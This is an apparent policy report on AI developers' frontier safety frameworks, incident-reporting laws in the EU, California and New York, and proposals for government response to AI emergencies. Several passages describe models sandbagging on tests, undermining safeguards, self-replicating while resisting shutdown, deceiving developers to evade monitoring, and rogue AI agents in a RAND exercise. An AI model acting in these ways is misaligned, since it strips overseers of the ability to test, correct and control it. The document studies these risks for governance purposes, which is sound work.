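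- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

The last criterion selects harms for which a response after the event would do the least good, so the framework favors specialist prevention and largely ignores harms that responders could contain. The requirement that a harm be measurable draws attention to dangers that somebody already knows how to test for, as a national risk register does.

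Three categories met the criteria, and each has two thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
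| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Does research at a superhuman level, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

At the High threshold in the first two categories, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before staff use it on a large scale, because a model skilled at hacking might get around the company's monitoring. A model that reaches High in self-improvement requires only protection against theft. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so it promised to halt development of any model that reached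 Critical until it had specified them.

The process begins with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory experiments. If the model has crossed it, a separate report lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each and the evidence that they work. The group can then recommend deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.

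The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may act without the group. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, object that this lets one person reject every safety recommendation. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision but does not have to approve it first.

OpenAI's safeguards are less threat-specific than its list. It considers three kinds of safeguard against misuse, which are making the model reliably refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, and limiting access to trusted users. All three can work against both biological and cyber misuse, and OpenAI expects to reuse most safeguards from one release to the next. The work of investigators who watch for suspicious accounts resembles the shared functions in FEMA's base plan. But OpenAI selects and tests these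 safeguards against known routes to a listed harm, so nobody has to show that they would also help with an unlisted one.

### What OpenAI took off the list

The 2025 version also has five "research categories", for abilities that may become dangerous but do not meet the criteria. These categories have no High or Critical thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Another is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. The other three cover a model undermining safeguards, copying itself while resisting shutdown, and helping to build nuclear or radiological weapons.

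Some of these categories still affect decisions. For instance, a model that combines long-range autonomy with a High ability in a tracked category needs a report on safeguards against its own misbehavior. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it must change its tests or assume the upper end of the model's possible abilities.

Nuclear weapons had been on the tracked list in 2023. OpenAI moved them off it partly because anyone building one needs fissile material and specialized equipment, and partly because it could not fully study the threat without classified information. The second reason concerns what OpenAI can measure and gives little indication of how dangerous the threat is. The company also dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its rules against using its products for political manipulation.

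OpenAI also gave lower priority to safety drills, preferring to have testers attack its safeguards continuously. Such attacks can show whether a safeguard holds, but not whether staff would know whom to call and what to shut down if it failed.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. The first version, published in 2024, let the company choose safeguards for each level case by case. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, recommends specific levels of security against model theft. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped five months earlier.

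Meta's staff and outside experts start by naming a catastrophic outcome, such as a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows best security practice. They then write scenarios that could lead to it and identify the abilities a model would need, such as solving hard hacking challenges at a professional level. Meta argues that the outcomes it wants to prevent will change less than the abilities of its models.

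The comparison below draws mainly on two surveys. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, analyzed the texts of all twelve frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Meta, 2025 |
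|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Risks that meet five criteria | Model abilities that could enable severe harm | Catastrophic outcomes |
| Threats | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | Biological and chemical, cyber |
| Levels | High and Critical | Mostly one per threat | Moderate, High and Critical |
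| Baseline for judging added risk | Mainly the tools of 2021 | Other widely available models | Existing tools, including other companies' models |
| If safeguards fall short | Halt development at Critical | Adapt safeguards to the case | Stop development at Critical |

Meta's method also produces a list, with scenarios attached, although it looks broader than the others. A later version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, comes closer to capabilities-based planning when it adds loss of control over AI systems. For this risk, it starts from two things Meta must remain able to do: judge a model's safety before deployment and monitor the model in use. Many different disasters could happen only if one of these failed first, so the framework does not try to list them, and many may be unforeseeable anyway. Meta uses the two requirements mainly to decide which model abilities to test for, so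 this is still some way from a plan for what to do after losing control.

### How outside reviewers scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, from the research group SaferAI, published their assessment in December 2025 and later revised it. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

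| Area (scores in percent) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Median of 12 | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 47 |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 21 | 28 | 21 | 27 | 17 | 39 |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 41 | 38 | 27 | 20 | 21 | 54 |
| Governance | 49 | 35 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 75 |
| Overall | 34 | 33 | 20 | 21 | 18 | 54 |

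The scores measure only what companies promised in one document. They don't reflect whether a company follows its detailed framework, or whether it has careful habits that a vague framework leaves out. The standard is also deliberately higher than anything AI companies have met, so the last column is more useful than the low averages. It shows that companies could write much stronger commitments without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where a company could copy the audits and risk committees that banks or airlines use.

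The reviewers also found that some promises had become vaguer. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave an example of a dangerous acceleration, which was a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". The review's entry on Anthropic covers the policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

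A more basic problem is that no company has said how much risk it will accept. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). All twelve frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, and none stated one as a combination of severity and probability. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* similarly found that companies often leave their risk thresholds implicit in the safeguards they choose.

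OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm and promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of it. Suppose an attack would kill 5,000 people. If safeguards cut its probability to 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is five deaths a year, while at 1 in 100,000 it is one death every twenty years. OpenAI could describe either result as sufficient, and an outsider could not show that it was wrong.

No framework set a clear numerical target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past a model's refusals. Without one, an AI company can show that it has a safeguard but not that the safeguard is good enough.

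### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum argues that frameworks should concentrate on risks with four features: AI makes them worse than existing tools do, the harm would be very large, there is a credible path to that harm, and it would be sudden or irreversible. Companies handle other risks through their ordinary policies. The Forum's members benefit from a short list because each risk on it can delay a product, but there are good arguments for their position.

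Developers can test whether a model poses a named threat. The Carnegie Endowment describes an experiment in which people without relevant expertise attempt laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon but use a harmless substitute. One group has the model's help and the other does not. If both groups do equally badly, that is evidence against the threat. As with the two-war plan, outsiders can check preparations for a named threat more easily than they can check a general promise. But checking is harder here than it was for the two-war plan, because AI companies often rely on private tests.

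A threshold also makes it clear when somebody must decide. Stelling and colleagues found that the strongest part of the frameworks' decision-making provisions was their rules on who approves development or release and on what basis. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for these rules.

A short list of threats can also focus prevention on irreversible harms, and the frameworks did affect developers' decisions about these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers announced in 2025 that their models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In May, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 as High in the biological category despite having no definitive evidence that it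 was. Both companies accepted stricter requirements before they were sure they needed them. This is evidence that their promises were not only for show, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would have stopped a capable attacker.

### Harms that nobody listed

Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's framework with a repository that sorts AI risks from the research literature into 24 categories. OpenAI prioritized testing in only three of them. The omission is less serious than it looks from this count, because the other 21 include unequal performance across social groups, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. These may be serious problems, but most are not sudden catastrophes, and OpenAI can address them outside the framework.

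The more worrying gap is that companies barely commit to searching for new threats. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks before deployment, and none scored above 10 percent. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI described its list of threat categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a team effort to find new ones. In the 2025 version, it promises to review the categories periodically but has no equivalent program. Meta did better at looking for new risks after deployment, with regular workshops that could add entirely new kinds of threat.

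A search lowers the chance that the next event is off the list (*q* in the earlier budget example), but it cannot reduce it to zero. Meta concedes that there may be "unknown unknowns". General safeguards such as monitoring and protection against theft would catch some of these. For the rest, the frameworks mostly lack plans for what the company would do once the harm had begun. The exceptions include NVIDIA, which promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans, and Anthropic, which promised procedures for incidents, including restricting access to a model.

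### Different thresholds for the same danger

Companies can agree on a threat and still disagree about when to act. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three developers. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale, so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It said in its policy in 2025 that such abilities might pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are worded much more similarly.

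The choice of baseline can matter as much as the wording. Suppose a company applies safeguards when its model raises an attacker's chance of success by 25 percent over the best tools already available. If five successive models each raise the chance by 20 percent over the one before, none triggers safeguards, yet the attacker's chance rises by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". If the baseline were fixed before the first model, the second would trigger safeguards because it would bring the total increase to 44 percent.

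Under a fixed baseline, a careful company may lose customers to a careless one without making anyone safer. OpenAI compromised by allowing itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Meta's 2025 framework depended more on competitors' models. It classed a model as Critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's out of that category.

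### Tests that cannot rule a capability out

A threshold is useful only if evaluators can tell whether a model has crossed it. Most tests set a task that is easier than causing the real harm, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails the easier task probably cannot do the harder one, but evaluators learn much less from a pass, because knowing the answers is only part of making a weapon. Easy tests could reassure a company in 2023, but they become less reassuring as models improve.

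Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. A hypothetical attacker might have a 50 percent chance of planning the attack well, a 10 percent chance of preparing the agent for use, a 10 percent chance of spreading it, and certain success at the other stages, which gives an overall chance of 0.5 percent (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1). A model that made the planning perfect would only double this, while one that raised the chance of preparing the agent to 50 percent would multiply it by five. Existing tests concentrate on the stages that depend on information, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much a model helps with preparing and spreading the agent. A company could thus overestimate the risk from a model that knows a great deal, or miss a smaller improvement at a stage where it would raise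 the overall chance more.

A poor result is not conclusive either. Better instructions, extra training or new tools may reveal an ability that the tests missed, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI therefore treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

When the evidence was uncertain in 2025, companies acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. That was feasible at the lower thresholds, where it meant applying safeguards they had already designed. At OpenAI's Critical threshold, the same caution would mean halting development, so the company would have a much stronger reason to interpret uncertain evidence as showing that the model had not crossed the threshold.

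## What governments wrote into law and national plans, 2025 to 2026

AI developers wrote the frameworks of 2023 voluntarily and could change them at any time. Governments have since turned parts of them into law. The EU's obligations for developers of the most advanced models began to apply in August 2025, and California and New York enacted their own laws later that year. These laws kept the developers' lists of threats and added a duty to report serious incidents, which in the EU also covers harms not on those lists. The laws are much less clear about who should act on a report.

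### The EU Code of Practice

According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies don't have to sign it, but regulators presume that a company following it is obeying the law.

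The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the Code's safety rules, requires every signatory to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. A signatory defines risk tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each one, much as OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. For every risk with tiers, it must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions. Companies need such forecasts anyway to have safeguards ready in time.

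Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. They list how their model could contribute to broad kinds of harm, such as harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They then judge which of these risks are systemic and write scenarios for them. This improves on the company frameworks of 2025, most of which promised no such search. But each company does its own search, and it has little incentive to search hard because each risk it finds brings more tests and possibly a delayed product.

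The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, was not well placed to make up for this. The experts who led the drafting wrote in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a foresight unit to do it.

Incident reporting depends much less on foresight, because the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its result, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model gave hospitals faulty advice about doses and 60 patients died, the company would have to report it, even though none of the four named risks covers this case.

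Under the Code of Practice, a company has 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on severity, and must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The two-day limit applies to incidents involving critical infrastructure (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. This information is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so signatories must keep track of it beforehand. A developer can do that without knowing what will go wrong, which makes it one of the few response capabilities in the Code.

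### Which incident duties the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules, but not the duty to report serious incidents involving the most advanced models. The law firm Freshfields distinguishes two incident-reporting duties in the Act. Article 55 applies to makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk systems", such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component of a medical device.

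The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission issued a reporting template for it that November (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Enforcement began on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

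The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. It did not change Article 73's starting date, so Mengesha and colleagues treat the article as in force since August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until they apply.

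### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Both laws mandate reporting. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

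SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

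This list also limits what developers must report. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four events: harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from a loss of control, death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model. The 60 deaths from faulty medical advice would probably not qualify, because the model did not help with a weapon, act without oversight, or escape control.

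California's deception clause requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause applies even if nobody has been hurt, so it covers incidents that a definition based on results can miss. Such a report could give other developers and the government time to prepare.

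| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named threats | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes without oversight, loss of control | Largely as in California |
| Search for unlisted threats | Required before a model's release | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
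| Main recipient | AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 also requires each framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. This requires the developer to have a response capability but lets it decide how good that capability must be.

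### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including where the company goes further than the law requires.

OpenAI's new framework covers the EU Code's four risks. The laws made OpenAI name two threats it had taken off its tracked list in 2025, nuclear weapons and persuasion, but could not supply a good way to measure them. Neither has a threshold that would trigger safeguards. The top two of the three weapons tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. Manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

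Loss of control has three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern AI improving itself. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long projects and can reliably avoid detection, even when the developer monitors its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading control. This threshold is hard to apply because a model that met it could also defeat the tests meant to find it. OpenAI would probably have to treat a model as over the threshold without proof, as it did with GPT-5.

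Under the framework, a risk is severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in one incident. This threshold is far below the Preparedness Framework's, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

Much less harm now counts as severe, but this seems to have had little effect on which model capabilities trigger stronger protection. In both cyber offense and weapons, Tier 2 closely matches the Preparedness Framework's High threshold and Tier 3 its Critical one. Helping attackers use known methods against several organizations at once still falls in Tier 1, although such a campaign could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI may believe that this help adds little to what attackers can already do.

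OpenAI's incident response plan is separate from the tiers and covers a range of AI safety incidents, including ones that no law requires the company to report. Warnings may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff first decide whether the event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then investigate its cause and extent and contain it if necessary. The company checks whether it has to report the incident to a government only after these steps. None of this requires OpenAI to have predicted the incident, so the plan would also be useful for threats that are not on the list.

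The response section is the all-hazards part of the framework. It goes beyond what most company frameworks offered in 2025, but it is also the vaguest part. The cyber tiers describe in some detail what a model must be able to do to reach each level, while the response section sets no standard for OpenAI itself, such as how quickly it could shut down every copy of a model or how often staff rehearse doing so. Without such standards, defense planners would call the response a task, not yet a capability. SB 53 does not require the public framework to be more specific, though OpenAI's internal plan may be.

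### The UK's risk list and its capability test

The British government uses both planning methods in separate exercises. Its National Security Risk Assessment, the basis for the public National Risk Register, ranks threats by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

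The two-year horizon is a serious limitation for AI. If officials expect models that can escape their operators to arrive in three years, the assessment omits them, even though the government may need all three years to pass a law and train people to use it. A short horizon makes more sense for floods, because a town that prepares for this year's flood is mostly ready for the next one.

The likelihood floor looks low, and some forecasts put severe AI risks well above it. But officials need one number for each risk, and when experts disagree enormously, whether a risk makes the list can depend on how their estimates are combined. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of some AI disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100 million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, far above the floor. The geometric mean, a common way to combine estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, is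 about 1 in 316,000, below the floor.

The register also classifies AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure on society rather than a sudden emergency. That category fits gradual job losses, for example, but not a model that takes down a hospital network overnight.

The second exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, measures what the government could do in a crisis. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led a review of all 23 of the UK's response capabilities, and for the first time a "red team" challenged the results. This was a sensible addition, given that American states had graded themselves under FEMA. Because the exercise tests functions, it can reveal a weakness that would matter in an AI crisis even if that crisis was never listed in the risk register.

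However, a government can pass such a test and still lack what an AI incident requires. A capability that works for floods and power cuts may not include the legal power to make a cloud company switch off a model, or staff who could tell whether it had done so. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the UK needs a set of AI scenarios to expose these gaps, and they found no body responsible for working out AI capabilities across departments. In their view, the assessment is the UK's only current route to preparing for a sudden AI emergency.

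### Who would act on a report in the United States

California's SB 53 sends reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes and so knows how to bring agencies together in a crisis. Under the law, the office collects and reviews the reports, passes some of them on and publishes anonymized summaries, but the law gives it no power to order a developer to shut down a model. The attorney general can sue developers that break the law, which may encourage compliance but would do little during an incident. If death or serious injury is imminent, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority may be the police. New York's reports go to a department that mainly regulates banks and insurers.

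No federal law assigns the job either. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident-response plans, but it is a policy document without the force of law. Federal agencies could still use their ordinary powers to deal with the effects of an AI incident, for example by helping hospitals recover from a cyberattack. Stopping the model that caused it would depend mostly on the developer's cooperation. Mengesha and colleagues object that reporting laws rely on a government being able to trace, contain and repair what companies report, and this criticism fits the American laws well.

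It fits the EU less well, because the AI Office can order a company to reduce a risk. However, it is doubtful that the office has enough staff to do this quickly. The Code's drafters wanted 100 staff in the office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU promised the office "adequate resources" in the amending regulation of July 2026 but gave no figure.

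Congress could fill the American gap, and by December 2026 members had made three major proposals, which the AI policy news outlet Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the California and New York duties would largely remain in force.

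The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan House bill that required independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Its audits and risk assessments follow the threat-based method, while its incident reports could also support a general response if someone had the means to act on them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. It leans furthest toward threat-based planning, because officials would have to decide which dangers to test for before approving a model.

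The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is harder to classify. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast model capabilities grow. Neither liability nor a limit on capability growth depends on a complete list of threats. A company would owe damages even for a harm nobody had foreseen, and slower progress would give defenders more time to prepare for whatever came next. But these measures act on developers and their models, and would not give a state a team that could restore a hospital's computers or trace a model that had copied itself to rented machines.

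All three proposals include the power to block a dangerous model. This comes closest to a response capability, provided officials could use it within hours on a model already in service. They would also need staff to detect the danger and confirm that the model had stopped running. Any such capability is some way off, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, and Congress has been slow to act on less ambitious bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

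## Proposals for general response capacity to AI harm, 2024 to 2026

Under the reporting laws of 2025, reports of AI harm go to offices that often lack the power or staff to do much about it. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, sums up the problem as "reporting is not response". Since 2024, several research groups have proposed ways governments could build the capacity to respond. They argue that society should prepare to absorb some harm from AI as well as try to prevent it.

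### Why prevention may not hold

The argument's premise is that access to a dangerous capability spreads over time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that training a model to a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a $100 million model would cost $1 million to reproduce four years later, and no government could easily supervise everyone with that much money.

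Safeguards can also fail while a model is still expensive to train. Anyone with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can often remove its safeguards cheaply. The weights of Meta's Llama model leaked a week after researchers gained access.

This evidence is stronger for older capabilities than for the newest ones. Restrictions on the most advanced models still give defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers have models of similar strength. Bernardi and colleagues accept this. They recommend that companies release models in stages, and they present adaptation as a complement to restrictions.

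"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing what AI can do or who can use it. It describes three points at which to intervene. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to employees of an arms manufacturer, gets into its computers and sells what he finds to a foreign state. The company can *avoid* some attacks by making employees' contact details harder to find. It can *defend* itself by training staff to spot such emails and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can *remedy* a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that the buyer cannot trust what he has bought.

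None of these measures is general. Bernardi and colleagues begin each plan with a threat model, as a threat-based planner would, and many of the resulting measures fit only that threat. The ability to rerun a manipulated election, for example, is no use in a power cut. The backup power they suggest for hospitals under cyberattack, however, also works after a storm. How late a measure acts in the chain of events therefore doesn't determine whether it works against many threats. Their most general recommendation is what they call resilience, the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses worked.

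### Noticing an emergency and passing the warning on

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the US government could handle three emergencies. In one, a company uses AI to speed up its own AI research until it loses control of the system. In another, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and users get around its safeguards to develop biological weapons.

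The company's employees would be among the first to see the danger in the cases of the runaway research system and the published model. Wasil and colleagues therefore want officials to interview employees regularly, place inspectors inside companies as regulators do at nuclear plants, and staff a hotline with people who can recognize an AI emergency.

The warning may still not lead to action. A junior official might not know whom to call, and a senior one might not understand why a model that is good at AI research is a security problem. A dedicated office would be responsible for passing warnings on, and would have written plans, agreed triggers and regular drills.

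*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate an AI incident. They form a flowchart that ends in international escalation, a lesser alert or no international action. Three kinds of event lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has yet suffered harm: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. Other incidents generally call for escalation if the harm is severe and containing it requires several countries to cooperate.

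The researchers applied the flowchart to ten documented cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. In one of the five, users of the chatbot Grok used its image generator to make sexualized images of people who had not consented, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image alone would rank as a minor incident, so the flowchart calls for incidents with a common cause to be assessed together. California's SB 53 applies to single incidents and has no such provision.

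Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of such harms and raising the alarm when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

The test is modest because the researchers chose the cases and judged the results themselves. On their numerical scale, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached the severity needed for escalation in any single category of harm. Both cases escalated only because the researchers judged the combined harm severe, and they acknowledge that the scale has no rule for adding up harm across categories.

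### Powers to act, at home and abroad

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed emergency powers in a September 2025 report on AI security incidents. According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon, the think tank wants the UK's planned AI bill to let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis. The bill would also require companies to report serious incidents, and officials would regularly test the country's readiness with the leading companies taking part. The emergency powers would fill a legal gap that a review of Britain's existing response capabilities could only identify. They would apply whatever the cause of the crisis, but would be hard to use against a stolen model running on computers abroad.

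*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, favors similar powers that take effect under conditions fixed in advance and remain subject to the courts. Most of its plan is international. Wilkinson and colleagues think that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements on the most advanced AI close to impossible for now, but that a crisis might briefly change this. They therefore want governments to have draft treaties ready, set up private channels between leaders and between experts, and give national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, including joint rapid-response teams.

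As a precedent for drafting a treaty in advance, they cite a US-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals, that existed years before countries agreed in 2016 to phase the chemicals down. They also compare the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and Covid-19. In the first two, governments could draw on institutions with recognized expertise, while the World Health Organization had no means of enforcement during the pandemic. Three hand-picked crises can't show how much the institutions mattered, particularly since the WannaCry response worked best within countries. The plan is also meant to secure lasting rules after a crisis, and a government could achieve that while doing little to limit the crisis itself.

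### RAND's rogue AI exercise

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) asked people what they lacked during a simulated crisis. They ran the same two-hour exercise four times at RAND over two months in 2025, with a total of 50 participants playing the president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

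The researchers drew seven capabilities from the discussions:

- shutting down selected machines and infrastructure together with the companies that run them
- analyzing an unfamiliar AI model quickly and tracing who made it
- deterring other countries from taking advantage of the crisis
- counterattacking a rogue AI
- communicating over channels that the AI has not compromised
- switching to backup systems for finance, food and health care
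- talking privately to China about a rogue AI

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. The country could have the means for both responses but could not carry out both at once. The players found some "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

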